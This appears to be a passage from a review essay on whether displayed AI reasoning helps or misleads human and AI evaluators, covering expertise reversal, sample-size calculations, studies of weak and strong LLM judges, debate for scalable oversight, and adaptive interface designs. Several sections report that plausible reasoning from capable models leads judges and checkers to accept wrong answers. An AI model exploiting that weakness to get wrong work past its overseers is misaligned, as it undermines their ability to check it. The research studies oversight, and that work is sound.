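The researchers measured expertise in very different ways, which may explain some of the disagreement between their results. The table covers the three experiments with the most detailed figures.

| Experiment | Measure of expertise | Direction of the result | Test of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues, trace or answer only | Self-report for each problem | Looks like a reversal | None reported |
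| Chen and colleagues, reasoning or label only | Profession | Both groups followed the AI more | None reported for reasoning |
| Morrison and colleagues, correct or incorrect explanation, AI right | Test score | Non-experts affected more | Significant |
| Morrison and colleagues, correct or incorrect explanation, AI wrong | Test score | With photographs, experts affected more | Not significant |
| Morrison and colleagues, overall accuracy | Test score | With photographs, non-experts lost 13 points | Not significant |

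A job title is a convenient measure of expertise but can be nearly meaningless on a narrow task, as the tutors showed. Self-reports can be collected for each problem, which helps because a student may know how to solve one integral and not the next. But they reflect confidence as well as knowledge. If confident people are also harder to persuade, a study based on self-reports could find that "experts" respond differently to reasoning even if knowledge makes no difference.

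A test is a better measure of expertise, provided it covers the same skill as the main task. The birding test did, but it used only six birds. The researchers then used an algorithm to divide people into two groups, which has the same weakness as splitting a class at its middle score. The experts averaged 84 per cent on a test in which half the birds were chosen to be easy, which is respectable but well below the level of a professional ornithologist.

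Another approach is to vary how familiar the material is instead of comparing people with different levels of expertise. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* asked 96 people about a program's classifications of handwritten digits, using either the familiar numerals 0 to 9 or those of Kannada, a language of southern India. Familiarity changed how quickly people responded to the explanations, and how correct and helpful they found them. Age, confidence and profession can't easily account for such differences. But nobody has professional expertise in recognizing digits, so the method can't show how a specialist differs from a competent amateur.

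The most useful measure of expertise is probably how well each person judges similar AI answers without seeing any reasoning. It tests the relevant skill directly and takes ten minutes to collect. Researchers should use a separate set of answers for this test. If they instead sort people by their scores on the answer-only part of the main experiment, some people will end up in the top group through luck. Those people's scores will tend to fall in the next part even if the reasoning does no harm, which would look like an expertise reversal.

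### How many people would a fair test need?

Interactions are hard to detect because they are differences between differences. Suppose displayed reasoning raises novices' accuracy by 5 percentage points and lowers experts' by 5, an interaction of 10 points. Researchers randomly assign novices and experts to see answers with or without the reasoning, making four groups of *n* people who each judge eight answers.

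With only eight answers, luck matters a lot. Someone who judges 60 per cent of answers correctly in the long run will have scores with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 8), or about 17 points. People also differ in ability, so the total standard deviation might be about 20 points. The interaction combines four group averages, which gives it a standard error of

2 × 20 / √*n*.

For an 80 per cent chance of a significant result at the usual 5 per cent level, the true interaction must be about 2.8 times its standard error. For a 10-point interaction, solving 10 = 2.8 × 40 / √*n* gives an *n* of about 125, or 500 people in all. Palod and colleagues had 25 people in each condition before dividing their judgements by familiarity. Even with 25 novices and 25 experts in each condition, they would have needed a true interaction of about 22 points for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

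Showing a full reversal is harder still, because the gain for novices and the loss for experts must each be significant. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point change within one group requires about 250 people per condition, so the experiment would need about 1,000 people, half of them experts. Even then, there would be only about a 64 per cent chance that both results were significant.

Poor measures of expertise increase the required sample size further. If a quarter of the people in each group really belong in the other, the observed interaction shrinks from 10 points to 5. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, or 2,000 instead of 500. When small studies find an interaction, they tend to exaggerate it, because only the largest estimates reach significance.

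Researchers are unlikely to recruit 1,000 radiologists, but they would need fewer people if each person judged more answers. In the example, raising the number of answers per person from 8 to 40 reduces the standard deviation from 20 points to about 13, and the number of people needed to detect the interaction from 500 to about 200. Showing each person some answers with reasoning and others without it, as Chen and colleagues did, reduces the number of people further because each person serves as their own comparison. The researchers would have to vary the order and use different answers in each format, so that nobody judged the same answer twice.

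## Do weaker and stronger AI judges differ in the same way?

Weaker and stronger AI judges respond differently to displayed reasoning, but mostly not as the expertise reversal effect predicts. In the most direct experiment, reasoning made weak judges less accurate and some strong judges more accurate. Much of the difference came from how readily the judges accepted answers. The strong judges' advantage disappeared when a more capable model wrote the reasoning.

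Researchers often use language models to grade other models' answers, so these judges are worth studying in their own right. They are also much easier to experiment on than people. A small model and a large one can each judge the same 500 answers with and without the reasoning, and nothing carries over from one attempt to the next. Researchers can also measure a model's ability directly by having it answer the questions itself.

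### Ten judges, with and without the reasoning

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested whether weak judges trust reasoning too easily while strong judges use it as evidence. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for questions from four datasets. Natural Questions has questions about single facts, such as when Toyota first came to the United States, and HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts. GSM8K has school arithmetic problems, and MATH500 has harder, competition-level math problems.

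Ten models judged the answers, but only six judged those to MATH500 questions. Tu and colleagues class GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as strong and the other seven as weak, based on their size and their own accuracy on factual questions. Each judge had to output "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not, without first writing its own reasoning.

On Natural Questions, 23.2 per cent of the answers were right. The table gives results for five of the judges, first with the answer alone and then with the reasoning. The acceptance rates and d′ follow from the published error figures.

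| Judge | Agreement with the truth | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| Llama3-70B | 54.0% → 41.4% | 94% → 94% | 58% → 74% | 1.35 → 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 74.0% | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 1.73 → 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 1.88 → 1.59 |

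All seven weak judges became less accurate when they saw the reasoning, while two of the three strong judges became more accurate and the third stayed the same. This is the opposite of expertise reversal. Tu and colleagues think weak judges are misled because a trace can stay coherent after an early mistake. For example, when asked about the girl in a Green Day video, Qwen3-8B linked the song to the wrong album and then gave a consistent account of the wrong woman.

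But d′ fell for all ten judges, including the strong ones. Most of these falls could individually be due to chance, and d′ can be misleading when a judge's threshold shifts this much. Still, there is no sign that the reasoning made strong judges better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It made them accept fewer answers, which helps accuracy when three-quarters of the answers are wrong. If half the answers had been right and Claude had kept the same acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, the reasoning would have lowered its accuracy from 81 to 74 per cent.

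Tu and colleagues' test on 70 right and 70 wrong answers from MATH500 supports this reading. All three strong judges did slightly worse when shown the reasoning, by 1.5 to 5.7 points. Two weak judges did much worse, with Qwen3-14B falling from 80.0 to 56.4 per cent, but Llama3-8B, also a weak judge, improved from 52.9 to 63.6 per cent.

### Too much scepticism and too much trust

On HotpotQA, 26.6 per cent of the answers were right, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 73.4 per cent. The strong judges became too sceptical when they saw the reasoning. Claude's accuracy fell from 84.6 to 78.4 per cent because it rejected about four-fifths of the right answers with the reasoning. DeepSeek accepted 62 per cent of the right answers without the reasoning and 32 per cent with it. GPT-4o caught more wrong answers but rejected more right ones, so its accuracy hardly changed.

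The weak judges' trust in the reasoning looks much better on GSM8K, where 94 per cent of the answers were right. Seeing the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 75.2 to 94.6 per cent, though it would have scored 94 per cent by accepting every answer. It accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, compared with 12 when it saw no reasoning. Of the five answers it rejected, four were wrong, so the reasoning made its rejections much rarer but more often correct.

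Claude scored only 70.0 per cent on the same arithmetic, up from 66.0. This probably reflects the instructions more than its ability, since it had to be sure of an answer without working it out. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that letting judges reason before their verdict helped most in mathematics and coding, and helped little or did harm on questions of knowledge and safety. The ban on reasoning is therefore a bigger problem for the GSM8K results than for those on Natural Questions.

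### When a stronger model writes the reasoning

The strong judges' advantage on Natural Questions depended on who wrote the answers. This table shows how many points of accuracy each judge gained or lost from seeing the reasoning.

| Author of the answers | Share right | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.2% | −25.0 | 0.0 | +12.8 | +8.2 |
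| Qwen3-14B | 31.2% | −18.6 | −3.4 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | −13.4 | −2.6 | +3.4 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.4% | −25.2 | −36.4 | −31.4 | −34.2 |

Claude gained 8 points from the smallest model's reasoning and none from the next one's. With DeepSeek's reasoning, it accepted 63 per cent of the wrong answers, up from 12 per cent.

In the last row, the strong judges' scores fell more than the weak one's, but they also started higher, so the difference may not be an expertise reversal. With DeepSeek's reasoning, every judge scored between 47 and 56 per cent, close to the 46.4 per cent it would have scored by accepting everything. GPT-4o and DeepSeek accepted nearly all the answers, right and wrong, so they seem to have been persuaded rather than distracted. Claude's result is harder to explain, because it accepted more of the wrong answers but fewer of the right ones, 78 per cent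 instead of 92. Distraction would have that effect, but one judge on one set of questions is thin evidence for it.

Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning is plausible and well structured even when its answer is wrong, but they didn't measure this. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, from 15 models that solved problems and checked one another's solutions. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong solutions by a weak solver, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 per cent of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Stronger solvers made fewer obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves.

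A checker's own ability helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard problems, better models were hardly better checkers. This suggests that expertise offers limited protection against a capable author's mistakes, although the study can't show how seeing the steps affected checking, because no checker saw the answer alone. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) similarly reports that even leading models, judging alone, do poorly at finding defects in long reasoning traces.

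Whether the judge and the solver come from the same model family may also matter. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that strong solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from their own model family. Shared family can't fully explain Tu and colleagues' results, because Llama and GLM judges also trusted Qwen's reasoning too much, and DeepSeek's reasoning misled judges from other companies.

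### Irrelevant facts and false ones

To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues added a few true but irrelevant statements to Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as that water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius. When the statements came at the beginning, the share of answers that the Qwen3-8B judge accepted fell from 91.0 to 61.0 per cent, about the same as when it saw no reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6 to 18.4 per cent. Acceptance fell much less when the statements came at the end.

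Making one statement false usually lowered acceptance a little further, but adding more false statements had no consistent effect. So both weak and strong judges reacted to a flaw that was obvious enough.

This doesn't mean they reacted well, because an irrelevant fact about water has no bearing on whether an answer is right. In this test, 44.8 per cent of the answers were right, but DeepSeek accepted only 1 per cent of all the answers when the true statements were at the beginning, so it must have rejected nearly every right one.

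### Newer judges

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on answers to 180 questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. Step-by-step reasoning raised average acceptance of right answers from 77 to 88 per cent and of wrong answers from 58 to 71 per cent. The judges' thresholds clearly fell, but their average d′ rose by only 0.09, which could easily be chance. The results for the tutors and non-tutors were similar.

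The explanations affected open models more than most commercial ones, and two commercial judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, became slightly better at rejecting wrong answers. Ability doesn't fully explain the difference, since GPT-5.6 Luna could answer only 47 per cent of the questions itself and four of the open models could answer more. Knowing the answer doesn't fully protect a judge either. On a separate set of easy questions, 93 per cent of which the judges could answer themselves, persuasive arguments still cut the rate at which they rejected wrong answers from 84 to 77 per cent.

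These data also contain weak evidence of a real reversal. With step-by-step reasoning, d′ fell for the four judges that knew the most answers and rose for eight of the other ten. But across all 14 judges, the correlation between ability and the change in d′ was only about −0.5, which is not statistically significant. The correlation was even weaker with plain justifications.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports a second result in the same direction. The weakest judge did 6.3 per cent better when two AI advisers resolved their disagreement step by step than when they debated, while two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse. This resembles expertise reversal in its original sense, but the result comes from one pair of advisers and doesn't compare reasoning with an answer alone.

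Other studies suggest that the important difference between judges is whether they check what they read. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that when a model defended its own answer, judges agreed with the answer more often, whether or not it was right. Adding a critic helped three of the five judges. Those three usually checked the critic's claims for themselves, while the other two often just summarised them. The three that benefited also had critics better than themselves at spotting wrong answers, so checking may not be the only reason. In legal cases, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models were much harder for a single advocate to persuade, perhaps because they relied more on their own analysis.

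### What can AI judges tell us about people?

AI judges show that reasoning can mislead an evaluator who can't check it, even without boredom, fatigue or a wish to please the experimenter. That makes the rival prediction about human novices more plausible. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) also found that AI-written arguments for and against an answer changed how plausible both people and models found it.

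But a weak model is not much like a human novice. A small model is usually worse than a large one at nearly everything, including reading carefully and following instructions. An experienced engineer who knows no law is still a capable reader, and may notice a contradiction that a small model misses.

People and models can also respond differently to the same material. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to choose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, before and after reading arguments. Debates between two AI systems raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, but among five commercial models with no assigned beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. One-sided arguments lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent and made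 no clear difference to people's accuracy. However, people started close to chance, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

AI judges are least informative about the harm to experts. Cognitive load theorists blame that harm on limited working memory, but a language model can refer back to any part of the text it has been given, so it doesn't have to keep earlier lines in mind as a person does. Models do have other limits, though. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) cites evidence that their performance drops as a task makes more demands at once, and *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) found human-like interference between related facts. Similar behaviour doesn't show that the causes are the same, and *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025), which itself draws on cognitive load theory, acknowledges warnings against equating human and machine cognition.

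It isn't clear that models show the ordinary benefit of worked examples either. In *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026), adding a worked example to the instructions changed GPT-5.5's success rate by 0.7 points and DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 1.3, and neither change was significant. Both are capable models, so a weaker one might have gained more.

Long, correct reasoning could overload a physician even if it never harmed a strong AI judge, and any harm to the judge might have a cause unrelated to working memory. The AI results are therefore more useful for designing human experiments than as evidence about human readers. Most studies of human evaluators vary who reads the reasoning but not how capable its author is, and for AI judges the author's ability could turn a gain of 8 points into a loss of 34.

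## Should the reasoning shown depend on who is evaluating it?

Students learn more when a teacher or program adjusts guidance to what they can already do. It isn't clear that adjusting AI reasoning to the evaluator would help similarly, because most experiments with redesigned reasoning have been better at measuring what people like than how well they judge. For now, letting people try a question first and keeping the reasoning available is probably safer than guessing who is an expert.

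### How tutoring programs adjust guidance

One common method is fading, in which each new worked example leaves more steps for the student to fill in. Reisslein, Reisslein and Seeling (2006) compared a fixed fading schedule with an adaptive one. They taught 65 high school freshmen to calculate the resistance of parallel circuits, using up to eight problems with three steps each. On the fixed schedule, students had to solve one more step after every two problems. On the adaptive schedule, they were given another step to solve only if they had succeeded so far. If they made a mistake, the next problem showed them how to solve that step.

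On test problems like the practice ones, students averaged 94.9 with adaptive fading and 86.8 with the fixed schedule. The gain came from students with lower school grades, who scored 94.6 versus 77.1. Students with higher grades did about equally well either way, perhaps because they were already close to full marks. Adaptive fading also helped on unfamiliar problems, though scores were very low (20.2 versus 6.9). The adaptive group saw fewer worked steps and practised for almost two minutes less, so extra guidance can't explain its success. The experiment supports adjusting guidance, but it doesn't test expertise reversal because none of the students knew the topic beforehand.

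A program can also measure knowledge before it chooses a format. In the rapid assessment that Kalyuga describes, students see a problem briefly and give only their first solution step. For 5(x − 2) = 15, a beginner might write 5x − 10 = 15, while a more skilled student might write x = 5 straight away. Scores on these rapid tests correlated with scores on ordinary tests at up to 0.92, and the rapid tests took as little as a fifth of the time.

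Kalyuga and Sweller built this test into an algebra tutorial in 2004. Students started with an amount of guidance that matched their first result. After each stage they took another quick test, and depending on the result they either moved on to a stage with fewer worked steps or repeated the one they had just finished. They learned more than students whose tutorial wasn't adjusted to their results (an effect size of 0.46). A later version that also used students' ratings of how difficult the tasks felt had a slightly larger effect (0.55). These gains are about as large as the average benefit of guidance for novices in the 2025 meta-analysis.

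A more recent test shows how hard it can be to say why an adaptive system works. In *Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Tithi, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied 113 university students learning logic. The students solved problems and worked through guided examples, which had missing links to fill in, and erroneous examples, which had mistakes to fix. For one group, the program chose at random. For another, it estimated what each student knew and gave guided examples to the weaker students and erroneous ones to the stronger. For a third, it followed a policy learned from earlier students' data.

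Both adaptive groups averaged about 72 on the final test, compared with 66 for the random group, and the benefit did not depend significantly on prior knowledge. The researchers suggest that adaptation itself may have helped. This is plausible for the second group, whose mix of tasks was almost the same as the random group's. But the other group's learned policy assigned guided examples 60 per cent of the time and erroneous ones only 4 per cent. Even the more knowledgeable half of that group scored 77.9, compared with 71.2 for similar students in the random group, so guided examples may have worked better for nearly everyone.

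All of these programs had the right answers, so a student whose step differed from the program's was wrong and needed more help. When an evaluator disagrees with an AI system, either may be wrong, so the disagreement doesn't show how much the evaluator knows. An organisation could estimate this by mixing in questions with known answers and seeing how well each person judges them, but someone asking a chatbot for advice has no such questions.

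### Showing reasoning only on request

The simplest way to avoid burdening experts is to hide the reasoning behind a button. Studies of students who control their own lessons suggest that this will suit experts better than novices. According to Kalyuga, giving students such control has had inconclusive results, more often negative than positive, because students need some knowledge of a subject to choose well. A novice may not realise that an answer needs checking, and so may not press the button.

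Many people wouldn't press a button to see the reasoning. Pang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, asked 16 people who used chatbots at least weekly how often they looked at a model's reasoning. Nine said rarely and two said never. Experiments in which everyone reads the reasoning may therefore exaggerate both the benefits and the harms of optional reasoning.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

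Asking people for their own answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a decision so that people think it through. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that interventions by Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance, but that such benefits often come with lower usability and satisfaction. Answering first does not fully prevent over-reliance, since physicians in the dermatology experiment always did so and the AI still led them to abandon 23 right answers.

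Answering first could be especially useful for people who know something the AI doesn't, such as a doctor who has met the patient. An expert who has already written down an opinion can at least compare it with the AI's. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found that people who saw the AI's reasoning trusted it more but made less use of what only they knew. Even the "extensive" reasoning in that study was fairly short, because the researchers condensed the full trace into three reasons so that people could read it in a reasonable time.

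Comparing an expert's first answer with the AI's also shows when the reasoning is worth reading. Suppose the expert is right 80 per cent of the time and the AI 90 per cent, their mistakes are independent, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer one time in ten. They agree on 72 per cent of questions, and 99.7 per cent of those shared answers are right. When they disagree, the AI is right 65 per cent of the time and the expert 29 per cent. An expert who read the reasoning only after a disagreement would skip it for most questions and miss very few errors.

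In practice, mistakes are rarely independent, because difficult questions are difficult for everyone. Agreement is also much weaker evidence when the evaluator is a novice, who may share the AI's mistake. Some answers are far easier to check than to find, and for these, asking the evaluator for a full answer first is wasteful. A first step, as in Kalyuga's test, might be enough.

### Summaries with steps that open

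A system can show a summary of the reasoning and let people open the steps they want to check, instead of hiding the reasoning altogether. Pang and colleagues tested something similar with Hippo, a program that turns a model's reasoning into a tree of topics. Users can edit the tree, answer questions from the model and collapse branches into summaries. Sixteen people used both Hippo and a plain version in which they could edit the reasoning as ordinary text.

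On seven-point scales, people rated the tree higher for helping them make sense of the reasoning (6.44 compared with 5.19) and notice its assumptions (6.25 compared with 4.69). But the questions were everyday ethical dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who takes advantage of one's hospitality, so the study couldn't measure whether people judged the answers correctly. Seven people said the tree made them more cautious about the final answer, and seven said it made them less cautious. Nobody collapsed a branch while the tree was growing, and only three did afterwards. One participant suggested starting with a short version that people could expand, a design that still needs testing.

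*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) reports an August 2026 experiment that did measure judgement. The analysis covered 80 people recruited online, who each judged four solutions to school arithmetic problems, two of them wrong. They saw either ordinary steps or self-contained ones, which a language model had written so that readers could check them one at a time. Each self-contained step stated its goal, assumptions and result, and readers could click to see which earlier steps it relied on.

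| | Ordinary steps (43 people) | Self-contained steps (37 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 5.69 | 6.09 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.43 | 5.83 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 68% | 62% |
| People who recognised at least one wrong solution | 24 | 13 |

People found the self-contained steps significantly easier to use and more useful, although the result for usefulness probably wouldn't have been significant in an ordinary two-sided test. They were 6 points less accurate at judging the solutions with these steps, a difference that could easily be chance. The rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 17 points worse to 5 points better, so a large improvement is unlikely.

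Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits, since the self-contained solutions were about three times as long. Repeating the context in every step means readers don't have to remember it, but gives them more to read. The experiment didn't compare novices with experts. Its main lesson is that designers can't rely on people's ratings instead of testing their judgement.

### Arguments for and against the answer

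A system can also argue against its own answer. Palod and colleagues compare this to asking reviewers of a scientific paper for arguments both for and against accepting it. In their experiment, two-sided arguments led people to accept fewer wrong answers than one-sided arguments did, but also fewer right ones. The study by Carro and colleagues gives this design some support, since debates between two AI systems improved people's judgements.

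Palod and colleagues also report that the best format depended on how familiar people were with the problem. Two-sided arguments helped people most when they weren't confident they could solve it, while traces and summaries seemed most helpful to people who were familiar with it. The first finding makes sense because novices are the least likely to think of an objection themselves. The second is hard to reconcile with the paper's figures, where people who said they knew the answer did no better with a trace or a summary than with the answer alone.

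One side of a two-sided argument always supports the wrong conclusion. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, the case against its answer will nearly always be misleading, and a novice may not be able to tell a serious objection from a weak one. It therefore seems sensible to show two-sided arguments only for questions that the AI often gets wrong.

### Guessing expertise from wording and typing

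A system could infer a user's expertise instead of asking about it. *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) tries to do this using the wording of a question and the rhythm of the user's typing. The researchers collected 1,270 questions from 40 people, mainly university students, working on tasks in chemistry, computer science and business. For each question, participants rated their own expertise from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). A language model then tried to predict this rating from the question, the typing data and ten earlier examples from the same person.

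Using wording and typing together, the model had an average error of 0.40 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.49 from wording alone and 0.79 from typing alone. Typing helped when the wording was misleading. One self-described expert asked the system to "tell me everything" about two methods of scheduling computer tasks, which sounds like a beginner's question, but typed the technical terms quickly and without corrections. The best earlier method had an error of 1.16, but this is a weak standard. About half the ratings were "novice", so a program that always guessed "novice" would have had an error of roughly 0.95.

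The paper reports that satisfaction rose from 3.71 to 4.36 out of 5 when the chatbot adapted its answers to users' self-reported expertise. A follow-up with 16 of the same people also tested adaptation to the expertise that ExPerT inferred. Satisfaction averaged 3.59 without adaptation, 4.01 with reported expertise and 3.98 with inferred expertise, so the inference seems good enough to please users.

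None of these figures measures whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. ExPerT also adapts the detail and vocabulary of an answer but doesn't control whether the steps behind it are shown. A novice might well prefer a simple, friendly explanation that makes a wrong answer easier to believe.

### Choosing a default for everyone

A designer who can't tell users apart has to choose one display for all of them. Let *q* be the share of novices, *g* the gain in a novice's accuracy from seeing the reasoning, and *c* the loss in an expert's. Showing the reasoning to everyone raises average accuracy when

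*qg* > (1 − *q*)*c*.

If showing the reasoning raises novices' scores by *g* points and lowers experts' scores by *c* points, where both are positive, it raises the average score only if the share of novices, *q*, is greater than *c*/(*g* + *c*). For example, if novices gain 6 points and experts lose 2, more than a quarter of users must be novices.

Both numbers depend on how often the AI is right. In the earlier example, which used invented acceptance rates to show how accuracy can mislead, seeing the AI's reasoning made the novice more trusting and the expert more critical.

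| AI right | Novice's gain (*g*) | Expert's loss (*c*) | Showing everyone pays when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 19.5 points | 2.5 points | More than 11% are novices |
| 70% of the time | 8.5 points | −2.5 points (a gain) | Always |
| 50% of the time | −2.5 points (a loss) | −7.5 points (a gain) | Fewer than 75% are novices |

When the AI is right half the time, *g* is negative because the novice accepts too many wrong answers. Showing the reasoning then helps overall only if there are enough experts for their gains to outweigh the novices' losses. If experts also lost accuracy, showing the reasoning would do harm with any mix of users.

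Real figures for *g* exist only for particular tasks. When Mishra and colleagues combined their two ways of presenting advice on car prices, explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. The share of wrong advice that people overrode fell from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, which could easily be chance. If we take both changes at face value, with an AI that is right 75 per cent of the time,

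*g* = 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 3 points.

The gain would become a loss if the AI were right less than a third of the time, or if, at its actual accuracy, following wrong advice did more than about six times as much harm as rejecting right advice. There is no comparable figure for *c* because experiments on professionals haven't clearly shown any loss. Any loss may be mostly wasted time, which a designer would have to weigh against accuracy.

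Sorting users by expertise can improve on a single default, but not always by much. Suppose half the users are novices and the AI is right 90 per cent of the time. With the invented figures, showing everyone the reasoning raises average accuracy by 8.5 points, and showing it only to novices raises it by 9.75. If the system misclassifies more than about 11 per cent of each group, sorting does worse than showing everyone the reasoning. The system also needs an estimate of the AI's reliability, because if the AI is right only 50 per cent of the time, the system should show the reasoning only to experts.

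### Can a system tell who is an expert?

Asking people to rate their own expertise is easy but unreliable. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) needed novice and expert data scientists for *From Curiosity to Caution*, a study of tools that explain a model's predictions. In their first round of recruitment, nearly everyone rated themselves highly, so the researchers dropped the self-rating scale.

An objective test produced 400 high scores, but most of the people the researchers interviewed knew less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers started again, recruiting through universities and professional networks and checking people's experience in interviews.

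Even this careful sorting didn't predict who would read the explanations best. On ten questions about the model and its explanations, the 11 novices averaged 80.9 per cent and the 12 experts 74.2 per cent. The difference could be due to chance, but Naqvi and colleagues attribute it to the novices studying the charts thoroughly while the experts skimmed them. A system that gave experts less to read because they need less might encourage more skimming.

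Expertise also changes from one question to the next. Participants in the ExPerT study raised their ratings as a topic became familiar and lowered them when they met something unexpected. A single expertise setting in a user's profile is therefore too crude. Asking users how much they know about each question is better, but in Palod and colleagues' experiment, even people who claimed to know the answer accepted many wrong ones.

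The most serious objection is that hiding the reasoning from experts could remove what they need to catch an error. For example, a mathematician checking that 8,633 isn't prime has much more work to do without the factors. In the bird experiment, experts were better at resisting a wrong answer when the photographs beside it didn't match. Hiding such clues would deprive experts of an advantage that novices mostly didn't have.

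It therefore makes more sense to collapse the reasoning for experts than to remove it, and to open it automatically when their answer differs from the AI's. Automatic opening wouldn't help when the expert and the AI make the same mistake, because the reasoning would stay closed and the expert would have no particular reason to open it.
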